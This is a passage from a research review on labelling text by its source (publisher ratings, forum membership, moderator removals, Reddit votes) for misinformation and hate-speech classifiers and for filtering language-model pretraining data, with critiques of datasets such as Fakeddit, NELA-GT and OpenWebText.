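Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) apply the same idea to Reddit forums in *r/Fakeddit*. They collected 1,063,106 posts and labelled each one by the theme of its forum. They relied on moderators to remove posts that didn't fit the theme, and dropped posts with a score below 1. This removes posts that readers disliked, but keeps posts that nobody voted on. They then read ten random posts from each forum and dropped the forum if any didn't fit.

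With only ten posts checked, a forum where 7% of posts don't fit the theme would still pass almost half the time (0.93¹⁰ = 0.48). The check also tested only whether posts fit the theme, not whether each one was true.

| Label | Examples of forums | What people post there |
|---|---|---|
| True | usnews, mildlyinteresting | News reports; real photographs with accurate captions |
| Satire | theonion, fakealbumcovers | Joke headlines; invented album covers |
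| Misleading content | propagandaposters, savedyouaclick | Propaganda posters; clickbait headlines |
| False connection | pareidolia, fakehistoryporn | Pictures whose captions don't match what they show |
| Imposter content | subredditsimulator | Text written by bots |
| Manipulated content | Replies in photoshopbattles | Doctored photographs |

The simplest version of the dataset combines the last five labels into "fake", which covers 54% of the posts. Few of these posts are false news in the usual sense. A classifier that can tell a joke headline or a doctored photograph from a news report hasn't necessarily learned to recognise a false report about an election.

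To test the labels further, two of Nakamura and colleagues' team separately sorted 150 random pairs of text and image into the six classes. Cohen's kappa was 0.54, which, as the paper describes it, measures how much the two researchers agreed with each other. The paper doesn't report how often either agreed with the forum's label, so the test doesn't show how accurate the labels are. We also can't tell how many of the disagreements were about whether a post was fake at all. Some may only have been about which kind of fake it was, which wouldn't affect the two-way label.

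### Recognising the publisher

Zhou and colleagues tested how much classifiers trained on NELA-GT-2018 depend on recognising outlets. They used equal numbers of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets, so guessing would be right half the time. First they split the articles at random, as most researchers do, which puts articles from the same outlet in both the training and the test data. Then they split them by source, so that no outlet appeared in both. Finally, they returned to the random split but shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that a respected newspaper could be labelled "unreliable" and a conspiracy site "reliable".

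| Model and what it reads | Random split | Source split | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weighting model, title only | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

The accuracy of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, fell by more than 16 points when it had to judge articles from unfamiliar outlets. The shuffled labels contain no information about reliability, so a model can predict them only by recognising the outlet, and RoBERTa still got 95.0% right. It could therefore have scored about as well as it did on the real labels for familiar outlets without learning anything about reliability. This doesn't prove that it did so, but the large drop on unfamiliar outlets suggests that it relied heavily on recognising outlets.

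The 96.9% is also too high to measure reliability alone. If it did, by the same calculation as for CoonTown, the share of unreliable articles would have to be at least 94 percentage points higher at the "unreliable" outlets than at the "reliable" ones. The "unreliable" outlets would then publish almost nothing accurate, which is hard to believe given the *Daily Mail* example and the amount of copying.

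The 80.4% is an average of very different results. Zhou and colleagues divided the outlets in five ways, and RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from under 60% to over 90%. It did best on outlets that resembled a training outlet with the same label. However, the researchers measured this resemblance using what RoBERTa had learned from the labels, which partly guarantees the result. In early experiments, training a model to reduce such differences between outlets brought no significant improvement.

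The source split is the more realistic test because a platform can use a list to block sites that already have a bad rating, so a classifier is useful mainly for new sites. New sites are also harder to classify in other ways. RoBERTa did worse on outlets with fewer than 100 articles, even when Zhou and colleagues combined its predictions for all of an outlet's articles. More of its mistakes were on political news than on sport.

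Accuracy depended less on when an article was published than on its source. The researchers trained models on articles from 2018 and tested them on each month of 2019. Accuracy didn't clearly decline over those months, so it doesn't seem to have depended on memorising particular events.

Fakeddit provides weaker evidence of the same problem. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model on the words in each post's title, ignoring their order, and it labelled 86.91% of posts correctly, compared with 86.44% for the BERT-based model of Nakamura and colleagues. If the task required understanding what a post claimed, BERT should have had an advantage. The simple model's most important words included "psbattle" and "colorized", which Nakamura and colleagues had identified as revealing which forum a post came from.

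But the two models probably didn't use the same text. Nakamura and colleagues say they removed those words, along with all numbers, before training. The simple model's list includes "2018" and "2019", so Zhou and colleagues seem to have used the original titles. Nakamura and colleagues also used BERT only to turn each title into a fixed list of numbers. Training the whole model on the task usually works better. The near-tie therefore shows that a few telltale words are enough for a high score on Fakeddit, but it doesn't show that BERT used them.

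Models can also predict fact-checkers' labels from features that don't show whether an article is true. In FakeNewsNet, fact-checking websites supplied a label for each article. Zhou and colleagues found that a simple model using only the titles was right about 78% of the time, compared with 81% for a BERT-based model that also used the text of the articles. The words most typical of unreliable articles were mainly celebrities' names, because the fact-checkers had picked many clickbait articles about celebrities.

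### 754,000 cheap labels and 1,273 expensive ones

Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) ran a competition, *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, that tested whether a program can learn about single articles from the reputation of their publishers. People labelled the test articles, so the results show how useful publisher labels are. The teams had to detect *hyperpartisan* news, which takes an extreme left-wing or right-wing position and ignores or fiercely attacks opposing views. A hyperpartisan article can be accurate, so the competition didn't test whether programs could detect falsehood.

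The organisers provided 754,000 articles from 383 publishers, labelled according to the publisher's bias, and 1,273 articles labelled by hand. They kept some of each for testing. The main test used 628 of the hand-labelled articles, half of them hyperpartisan. None came from the publishers of the other 645, which were used for training. Forty-two teams took part.

| Team and rank in the main test | How it used the publisher-labelled articles | Accuracy on hand labels | Accuracy on publisher labels |
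|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner, 1st | Not in its final program | 82.2% | 64.3% |
| Sally Smedley, 3rd | To find telling phrases | 80.9% | 62.5% |
| Clint Buchanan, 10th | To learn how words are used in news | 77.1% | – |
| Joseph Rouletabille, 21st | For all its training | 72.5% | 68.0% |
| Tintin, 27th | To do well on publisher labels | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| Kit Kittredge, 35th | For all its training | 57.8% | – |

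The winning team trained on the 645 hand-labelled articles. It also tried adding the much larger publisher-labelled set, but found no way to improve its results with it. Five teams trained only on publisher labels and reached accuracies between 57.8% and 72.9%. Tintin ranked first when scored against publisher labels but 27th against hand labels, so a team that chose its program by its score on publisher labels could have picked a poor one.

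The large set was still useful to some teams. The Sally Smedley team searched it for phrases that distinguish hyperpartisan publishers from others, then looked for those phrases in the hand-labelled articles. The Clint Buchanan team used it to pre-train a language model before training on the hand labels, and reported that this raised accuracy. Pre-training helped in a similar way with HateBERT.

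Kiesel and colleagues had expected the size of the large set to make up for its errors. They suggest that it didn't because the errors affect the most informative articles. A calm report from a hyperpartisan site could teach a classifier to distinguish the site's writing style from partisanship, but the publisher label marks that report as hyperpartisan. Their explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the theory that more data doesn't help when errors follow a pattern.

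In her master's thesis, *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection*, Yeh (2019) tested this more directly by training similar simple classifiers on each kind of label. On the competition's articles, some classifiers trained on publisher labels had an F1 of 85% to 90% when she tested them on more publisher labels. On hand labels, the best classifier reached only 63%, compared with 54% for calling every article partisan. The best classifier found 80% of the partisan articles, but only 52% of the articles it flagged were partisan. Classifiers trained on hand labels had an F1 about 10% higher on average. Increasing the number of publisher-labelled articles from 5,000 to 300,000 made almost no difference.

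Yeh also compared publishers' ratings with the share of their articles that people found partisan. The correlation was 0.55 for 16 publishers in the competition data, but only 0.21 for 11 Dutch newspapers, which she had rated by their readers' political views. People found nearly the same share of articles partisan in the three newspapers she had classed as partisan (115 of 427, or 27%) as in the other eight (86 of 339, or 25%).

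The Dutch newspapers are a difficult case because all of them are professionally edited and fairly moderate. The readers who judged the articles also agreed poorly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18). Publisher labels probably work better for separating propaganda sites from established newspapers, but even then they need to be checked against individual articles.

### What ratings can measure

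Publisher ratings make more sense as a measure of publishers than of individual articles. It helps that different raters mostly agree. Kiesel and colleagues compared two lists of several hundred publishers each, one from BuzzFeed News and one from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the lists differed on only nine publishers.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison, covering six sets of expert ratings and 11,520 websites. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The researchers filled in missing ratings statistically and combined the sets into a single score, which accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings. They left NewsGuard's figures out of the published score because of NewsGuard's licence.

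Ratings that generally agree can still differ widely on individual sites. The table shows four examples on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Professional fact-checkers | Iffy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1 |
| What Does It Mean | 0.11 | 0.00 | 1 |

The Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, and Lin and colleagues gave every site not on it a perfect score of 1. The last site therefore got a 1, although the other two raters put it near the bottom. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) warn that a site's absence from *CRED-1*, their newer open list, means only that its reliability is unknown.

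The label also depends on the cut-off. NewsGuard considers a site with fewer than 60 points out of 100 generally below basic standards, and many researchers use that cut-off. Applied to the other scales, it would class as unreliable 80% of the sites rated by the professional fact-checkers but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, another rating organisation. This is partly because the two chose different sites to rate. Half of the 2,672 sites in CRED-1 are in a "mixed" category, which means they publish some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading content. Researchers who use a two-way label have to class each of these sites as reliable or unreliable.

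Lists may also agree because one draws on another. CRED-1 takes many of its ratings from Iffy, which bases its own on Media Bias/Fact Check. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their combined score would retain any bias shared by all the raters. They also write that a site's articles are rarely, if ever, uniform in quality, and that low-rated sites often reprint articles from sources such as the Associated Press.

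These problems matter less when researchers compare large groups of posts. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* uses site ratings to compare how users of seven social media platforms engaged with posts that linked to the rated sites. Having some wrong labels does little harm to such a comparison, as long as they are about equally common on each platform.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt X's recommendation algorithm and tested changes to it in a simulation based on 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. To identify misinformation, they labelled tweets by the sites they linked to, and they say openly that these labels measure the credibility of the source. They explain that when X has to decide whether to recommend a new tweet, the source's credibility is known, but there is no verdict yet on the tweet's claims.

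This is a reasonable choice for their question, but it has two drawbacks. Only about 2.2% of the tweets got a label, because most tweets contain no link and many links lead to sites on neither of the two lists. The label also doesn't depend on what the tweet says about the link, so when a user shares an article from a conspiracy site to mock it, the tweet is labelled "low-credibility". Li and Gao's results are therefore about tweets that link to particular sites, even though the paper's title refers to misinformation.

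### Why concentration doesn't settle the matter

Weld, Glenski and Althoff (2021), in *Political Bias and Factualness in News Sharing*, found that 109 Reddit forums, or 0.5%, accounted for 99% of potential exposures to extremely biased or low-factual news sites. They studied 35 million news links that users posted between 2015 and 2019, and used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to identify these sites. They estimated each link's potential audience from the forum's number of subscribers at the time. With exposure so concentrated, labelling those forums might seem to be enough.

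Weld and colleagues see this as support for Reddit's policy of banning whole forums. But exposure to Reddit content of all kinds was even more concentrated, because a few forums have very large audiences. So the 109 forums may be on the list mainly because they are large.

The 99% is also a kind of recall and doesn't measure precision. In an invented example, the 109 forums contain 990,000 news links, 9,900 of them to low-rated sites, and all other forums contain another 100 links to low-rated sites. Labelling every news link in the 109 forums as low-quality would catch 99% of the links to low-rated sites, but only 1% of the flagged links would lead to one.

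Even an article on a low-rated site isn't necessarily false. If one in five of those 9,900 articles were false, 1,980 of the 990,000 flagged links, or 0.2%, would lead to a false article. Weld and colleagues couldn't measure how many of the linked articles were false, because they took the label "low factual" from the site's rating. They did find that Media Bias/Fact Check agreed well with another list of verified and suspicious sources, with a kappa of 0.82 across links that both lists covered. The two lists therefore mostly classify the same sites in the same way, but this agreement doesn't show whether the articles on those sites were false.

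Independent fact-checks are too rare to show whether most articles are false. Loth and colleagues searched Google's database of fact-checks for all 2,672 sites in CRED-1 and found any for only 67 of them (2.5%). Those 67 sites had 332 checked claims in total, 52 of them from one site.

### True stories that mislead

Another weakness of publisher labels is that misleading stories often start from accurate ones. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 of the most popular stories from junk news sites on British Facebook pages, one for each day of the study. Nearly all distorted or exaggerated reports by established outlets instead of inventing facts. The label "unreliable" is fair for these stories, but a classifier can't easily learn what is wrong with them, since most of their facts also appear in articles labelled "reliable".

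Publisher labels do worse in the reverse case, where accurate articles from a reliable source are used to mislead. Suppose a member of the forum that complains about immigrants links to every report in a respected newspaper of a crime by an immigrant, but never to its reports of crimes by anyone else. Every article is accurate and gets the label "reliable", yet someone who relied on the forum for news would get a false picture of who commits crimes.

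Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied how this kind of selection works in *Curation Bubbles*. A *curation bubble* is a group of users who share and read stories that come from many sources but have a consistent appeal. The researchers analysed what was shared in 2017 and 2018 by 1.6 million Twitter accounts linked to American voter records, along with Facebook data from 2017 to 2021, and found partisan bubbles on both platforms.

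Green and colleagues point out a problem with a common way of scoring news sites by the politics of the people who share them, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). If Democrats share 50 of a newspaper's stories and Republicans share 50 different ones equally often, the newspaper scores zero and looks moderate, even though each story appeals to only one side. Green and colleagues add that a favourable story may be most useful to partisans when it comes from a neutral or opposing source, because readers find it more credible.

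The study measured political appeal, not truth, so it doesn't show how often people use accurate stories to mislead. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) address that more directly. They use *co-sharing*, or which articles people share together, to identify mainstream news that people use to promote potentially misleading narratives. Co-sharing provides information that neither the publisher's rating nor the article's text contains.

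*Different Spirals of Sameness* describes a case in which a mainstream story was wrong and conspiracy sites used the mistake as a reason to distrust mainstream media. Labelling articles by publisher would mark the mistaken report as reliable and the articles pointing out the mistake as unreliable.

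## Whose harmless speech gets labelled harmful?

Labelling errors affect some people more than others. Members of targeted groups write about the same subjects as the people who attack them, and some use slurs about themselves as a sign of solidarity, so their harmless posts can be mistaken for attacks. Moderators also seem to be stricter with their political opponents. People who label text by hand make some of the same mistakes, but a researcher can change their instructions or replace them and have the text labelled again.

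### Writing about the same subjects as the attackers

Hateful forums and support forums share much of their vocabulary, so a classifier trained on a hateful forum may flag harmless posts by the people that forum attacks. Suppose a bakery owner's daughter posts that someone broke the bakery's window because her family are immigrants. The classifier may flag her post because it has many of the same words as a forum that complains about immigrants. If a developer uses the classifier to filter training data for language models, her post may also be left out of that data.

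Yoder and colleagues tested how often their classifier of white supremacist language mislabels harmless sentences. They used 762 non-hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of invented sentences for testing hate speech detectors. Each mentions a marginalised group or contains a slur. Some praise the group, and others quote an insult to object to it. When all the harmless training examples came from neutral sources, such as Reddit's politics forum, the classifier correctly classified only 60.5% of the sentences. When some came from anti-racist forums, blogs and organisations, it correctly classified 69.2%.

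Yoder and colleagues achieved this improvement by adding more source labels, marking everything from the anti-racist sources as harmless. This slightly lowered average AUC on their four hand-labelled test sets, from 0.843 to 0.828. The classifier still flagged 31% of the harmless sentences, so choosing better sources reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

### Using the forum to understand a comment

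A forum's name can also help a classifier interpret a comment without deciding its label. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* tested this on 39,811 Reddit comments that each contain a slur. Annotators had read every comment and labelled 51% derogatory. They judged that the writers of 553 comments were reclaiming the slur, as when gay men use an anti-gay word for themselves. The word had a different meaning in another 1,998 comments. For example, one slur for transgender people is short for "transmission" in a Honda car forum.

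The researchers first counted the active users shared by each pair of forums, among about 10,400 forums, and used the counts to make a map that places forums with similar users close together. The three nearest neighbours of gaybros, a forum for gay men, were all forums for gay people. CoonTown's nearest neighbours were other racist forums. A forum called "racism" was close to Blackfellas, a forum for Black users, which is consistent with Saleem and colleagues treating it as a support forum. The map could help researchers find supportive and hostile forums whose names are misleading. But the paper demonstrates this with only eight hand-picked forums, so it doesn't show how often the method would be wrong.

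The researchers then trained one copy of BERT on the comments alone and another on the comments with the forum's name attached. The table shows how often each classifier flagged a comment as derogatory. The last column gives Perspective's results for comparison.

| How the comment uses the slur | BERT, comment only | BERT, with forum's name | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an insult (flagging is correct) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 70.8% |
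| Reclaimed | 47.2% | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Neither as an insult nor reclaimed | 10.3% | 9.0% | 53.1% |
| With a different meaning | 6.3% | 5.1% | 10.7% |

Giving the classifier the forum's name reduced false alarms by about 14%, from 2,104 to 1,819, without making it miss more insults. False alarms fell most for reclaimed slurs, although BERT still flagged two in five of them.

Adding the forum's name corrected 765 false alarms but caused 480 new ones. According to the paper, the harmless comments it helped to classify came mostly from supportive forums, and the insults mostly from hostile ones. BERT had probably learned to flag comments in hostile forums more readily, which would explain some of the new false alarms. The training and test data contained the same forums, so the name might help less for a forum that wasn't in the training data.

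In this experiment, a person read and labelled each comment, and the classifier received the forum's name only as an input it did not have to rely on. When the forum itself determines the label, every comment in CoonTown is labelled harmful, even one that quotes a slur to object to it.

### Group members disagree about reclaimed slurs

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested how far members of a group agree when they judge slurs against it. They recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. The study covered three slurs, against Black people, gay people and women. Each annotator chose one that people in their own community had reclaimed and read 100 posts containing it. Six to nine annotators read each set of posts.

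The annotators judged whether each use was derogatory. They also decided whether they would want a moderation program to report the post as hate speech, first assuming the writer belonged to the group and then assuming the writer didn't. The table shows how much they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Slur against | Is it derogatory? | Report it if the writer belongs to the group? | Report it if the writer doesn't? |
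|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gay people | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Black people | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

These figures are very low. On slurs against Black people by outsiders, the annotators agreed no more than they would by chance. Interviews with seven of them suggest some reasons. One transgender annotator didn't use the anti-gay slur because they felt it belonged to gay men. Other interviewees had grown up hearing the slur against women only as an insult and learned of reclaimed uses later, for instance at college.

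Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's score for "identity attack", which runs from 0 to 1, with the share of annotators who would report the post. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the writer was an outsider and 0.42 when they assumed the writer was Black. Perspective gave every post with this slur a score of at least 0.40. For the anti-gay slur, the gap was about 0.3 under either assumption. Perspective scored one post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once far too high; the post used the British slang word for cigarettes.

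A program that sees only the text can't avoid part of this gap, because the annotators were told what to assume about the writer. Chance and colleagues oppose having programs guess who belongs to which group, since that would support surveillance. Their comparison is rough, because with six annotators, one changed answer moves the share by 17 percentage points. The researchers also don't claim that a few people who know AI research represent their communities.

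The results still show a problem for provenance labels, because members of the same group disagree about whether reclaimed slurs are harmful. If a moderator removes a post containing one, the removal label records only one opinion. Labelling a whole support forum harmless would prevent false alarms on reclaimed slurs, but it would also apply that label to words that some members find hurtful.

### Whose posts do platforms remove?

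Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 Americans whether a social media site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender people, 46% reported that a site had removed content, compared with 26% of people who were neither transgender nor non-binary. So did 34% of conservatives and 25% of political moderates.

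Black participants were more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% versus 10%), but they didn't report significantly more content removals. Conservatives and transgender people had also lost accounts more often than their comparison groups.

The researchers then analysed a second survey, in which 207 people from these three groups described what the sites had removed. The table shows the share of participants who said the sites had removed each kind of content. Some people belonged to more than one group.

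| What the site removed | Conservative | Transgender | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false claims | 20.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Content about Covid-19 | 18.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| "Adult" content that followed the site's rules | 2.9% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| Criticism or insults aimed at a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1.4% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
| Content about racism or racial justice | 1.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |

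Haimson and colleagues concluded that the content removed from conservative participants had mostly broken the sites' rules, for example with false claims about Covid-19 or hate speech. Content removed from transgender and Black participants more often followed the rules or fell into a *grey area*, where it was unclear how the rules should apply. Facebook removed one transgender participant's link to an educational blog about genital surgery, even though its rules allowed nudity in that context. Another transgender participant had content removed for saying "Men are trash" when writing about being sexually assaulted.

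The researchers call the second post a grey area because men have more power than the person criticising them. This classification is partly a moral judgement, since a rule that protects every gender equally would forbid the post.

All of this evidence is self-reported. Haimson and colleagues couldn't see the removed posts, so they judged them from the participants' descriptions. They asked only about removals that people disagreed with, and they note that they are all politically liberal themselves and that this affected their analysis. The first survey counted people who had had something removed at least once, not the share of their posts that sites removed, so people who post often had more chances to be counted.

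Some evidence doesn't depend on users' memories. Haimson and colleagues cite press reports that Facebook's researchers tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts in 2019 and found that Black users were 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts. On YouTube, Jiang and colleagues linked heavier moderation of comments on right-leaning videos to misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. In a follow-up study, they found no difference in the likelihood of moderation between left- and right-leaning videos. These results support the view that many removals of conservatives' content are due to what they post.

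Why posts are removed matters more for labelling than how many are removed. Suppose moderators remove 40 posts from each of two groups, and 30 of the first group's removed posts are harmful but only 10 of the second's. The removal label then has a precision of 75% for the first group and 25% for the second. A classifier trained on all 80 posts would learn from the second group's 30 harmless ones that this group's way of writing is a sign of harm.

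### Moderators and their political opponents

On Reddit, users moderate their own forums, and the reasons for removal differ between forums. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, studied whether moderators' politics affect what they remove. The study covered more than 600 million comments, according to Dataconomy (2024). Huang told Godfrey (2024) in an interview for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* that moderators in over a hundred local forums were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, and that this bias was not limited to one side.

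Dataconomy also reports that users averaged 58 and moderators 62 on a political scale from 0 (firmly Republican) to 100 (firmly Democratic). That small difference doesn't measure the bias in removals, which depends on how each comment compares with the views of the moderators who judge it. A conservative forum and a liberal one could remove opposite opinions at the same rate.

The study is observational, so political bias may not be the only explanation. People may be ruder in a forum where most users disagree with them, and moderators may be responding to the rudeness.

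Nautilus describes an experiment in which participants decided which comments to remove. People who identified very strongly with a political cause removed almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those more in line with them. People who identified with it weakly removed about 20% of each. If both kinds of comment were equally common, nearly two thirds of the comments removed by the strongly committed group would be opposing ones. A classifier trained on those removals would learn to treat the other side's vocabulary as a sign of harm.

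Moderators often act on reports from users, who might also be stricter with some people than with others. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Feezell, Conroy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,500 Americans. The researchers wrote four inflammatory posts that broke no common platform rule, and randomly varied the name and photograph of the supposed author. Participants were no more likely to report a post if its author appeared to be Black or female. Whether participants were of the same race or gender as the author made no significant difference either. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report each of the four posts.

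This is good evidence against the idea that users report people simply because of their race or gender. But the text was the same for every author, so the experiment couldn't detect bias against a dialect or against posts about racism. It was also done in a survey, and people may behave differently on a real platform. If the result applies to real platforms, unequal reporting is more likely to come from what people write and who reads it.

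### Are hand labels any fairer?

Hand labels are biased too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence on African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hand-labelled datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. That year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five hand-labelled Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende and colleagues, 2024) compared six existing tools on four datasets and still found bias in most of the tools.

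Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. The words hadn't changed, so some of the original "offensive" labels must have come from the annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect or their assumptions about the writer, rather than from what people wrote.

Labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that conservative annotators, and those who expressed more racist beliefs, were less likely than other annotators to call anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. This association suggests that the same annotators may both miss attacks on Black people and flag their ordinary speech. Making a detector less sensitive to the dialect wouldn't solve both problems because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it would also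 give the dialect's speakers less protection from abuse.

Even correct hand labels can produce a biased classifier if harmless examples are rare. Only 1.4% of the comments in the community context study reclaimed a slur, which probably helps explain why BERT flagged nearly half of those that did. The same paper cites a dataset of Wikipedia discussions in which 58% of comments containing "gay" were labelled toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. Many of those labels may be right, because people use the word as an insult, but a classifier trained on them can learn to flag a comment in which a woman says she is happy to be gay.

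Hand labels and provenance labels share several biases. Moderators and annotators can both misread a dialect or let their politics affect their judgement, and either kind of training data may contain too few harmless posts by the people whom hate speech targets. Provenance labels also have biases that come from the platform and don't affect an annotator who sees only the text. Moderators may remove a comment because its author's account is new, because its author has broken rules before or because the forum bans criticism of its moderators, and they may depend on other users to report comments.

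Hand labels are also easier to correct. A researcher can tell annotators about the dialect, recruit people who speak it, and measure how much the annotators disagree. A removal record contains only the moderators' original decision.

Provenance labels may have one advantage over crowdworkers' labels. The moderators of a support forum know how its members talk, so they may recognise a reclaimed slur that a crowdworker would label as hate speech. These studies used different posts and measured bias in different ways, so they can't show which kind of label is fairer overall.

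## What happens when provenance decides what language models are trained on?

Choosing a language model's training text by its source lets in a good deal of harmful text and keeps out some harmless text. In recent open datasets, lists of blocked sites remove a few percent of web pages at most and mainly target pornography and spam. It also isn't clear that developers should remove all hateful text. In one experiment, small language models whose training data included 4chan posts were easier to make less toxic afterwards.

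### From the web to a training set

A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it is trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers then use much smaller sets of examples to train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

Most open collections of pretraining text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that the developers of these collections compete on how they filter it. The Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion pages for the open model it describes in *Olmo 3* (2025). Only a program can sort that many, and one of the easiest things for it to check is where a page came from.

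### Pages that Reddit users upvoted

In 2019, OpenAI built WebText, the training text for its model GPT-2, from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It included a page only if the post linking to it had a score of at least three, and it excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive forums.

The threshold is an indirect vote label because users voted on the post linking to the page, and some may never have opened the page. The votes also came from the forum where the link appeared, so an essay demanding the expulsion of immigrants could easily meet the threshold in a forum where users complain about immigrants.

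*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined what this method had let in. OpenAI's collection didn't include the pages' addresses, so the researchers looked for pages that also appeared in OpenWebText, a public imitation with the same vote threshold. They traced at least 212,000 pages in OpenWebText, about 3%, to links in forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted). At least 63,000 of the pages in both collections had been linked in such forums. GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 pages shared in r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared in r/WhiteRights.

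The researchers also looked up news sites' reliability ratings. At least 12% of the shared pages from rated sites came from sites with low or mixed reliability. Less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of pages that Perspective rated as toxic (correlation −0.35).

A link in a banned forum doesn't make a page harmful, since members of r/The_Donald could share ordinary news reports. Pages from banned and quarantined forums were more toxic than other pages, but Perspective rated only 2.1% of all OpenWebText pages as toxic.

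OpenAI's list of excluded forums doesn't seem to have helped much. Banned and quarantined forums supplied about 2.7% (63,000) of the 2.3 million pages found in both GPT-2's training data and OpenWebText, nearly the same share as in OpenWebText as a whole. If the list had covered many of those forums, we would expect a lower share among the pages OpenAI kept, unless other forums had linked to the same pages. Perspective rated 4.3% of GPT-2's training pages as toxic, twice the share in OpenWebText, but the two collections cover different periods, so this comparison can't show what the list achieved.

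### Lists of blocked sites

A list of blocked sites labels every page by the kind of site it is on, much as a publisher label does. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million addresses, originally meant for universities. Nearly 99% of them are in the "adult" category. The other categories that the builders used, such as phishing, dating and gambling, are much smaller. The hate and racism category has only a few hundred addresses, so the list can remove very little hate speech.

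Recent open datasets still use blocklists. *FLUX* (2026) blocks every site on UT1, a public list from a French university. *CuraWeb* (2026) combines public lists with its own rules against spam and adult sites. Olmo 3's developers instead searched each page's address for banned words and parts of words.

| Dataset | What the filter removes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Pages with a banned word or part of a word in the address | 0.9% of pages |
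| *FLUX* | Pages on sites in the UT1 list | 0.26% of text |
| *CuraWeb* | Pages on spam and adult sites | 5.5% of pages |

The CuraWeb figure is not directly comparable because its builders had already removed duplicate pages. Other filters remove far more. For example, Olmo 3's rules against very short and very long pages removed about 40%.

Some developers do use site lists to filter out false or toxic text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model for phones, and fake news is among the UT1 categories its filter blocks. Like any label applied to a whole publisher, this also excludes a site's accurate articles. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes removing web addresses that an existing dataset had tagged as toxic. That dataset based the tag on the UT1 lists, which also cover advertising and phishing.

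A few wrong entries in a blocklist can remove many harmless pages. The RefinedWeb builders tested their blocklist on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million. When they inspected the addresses with more than 4,000 matches, they found popular culture news sites and blogging platforms. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they were large enough to account for a significant part of the pages it removed.

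*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist that includes many harmless sites because it was designed to favour recall over precision, in order to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models. The dataset also excludes the whole of 5ch.net, a large Japanese forum, by name.

Reddit's own text goes through similar filters. *FlexOlmo* (2025) excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or not safe for work, dropped deleted or removed posts, and kept only the highest-scoring direct reply to each remaining post. It then narrowed the collection to 151 forums with academically useful content, so most of the forums it left out were not among the 26,123.

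A site may be left out of training data for reasons other than being judged harmful. *Apertus* (2025) excluded sites that had opted out of crawling by AI companies, and removed their older pages as far back as 2013. Text on a reputable site isn't always trustworthy either, because outsiders can get text into training data through public comments, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed.

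### Text that resembles a favourite forum

Votes also shape newer datasets through classifiers that choose which pages to keep. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers trained a classifier to recognise high-quality text. Half of its 400,000 training examples were random web pages, labelled low-quality. The other half combined instructions and answers from an existing dataset with posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each post came with its highest-scoring answer. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another open dataset that uses this classifier.

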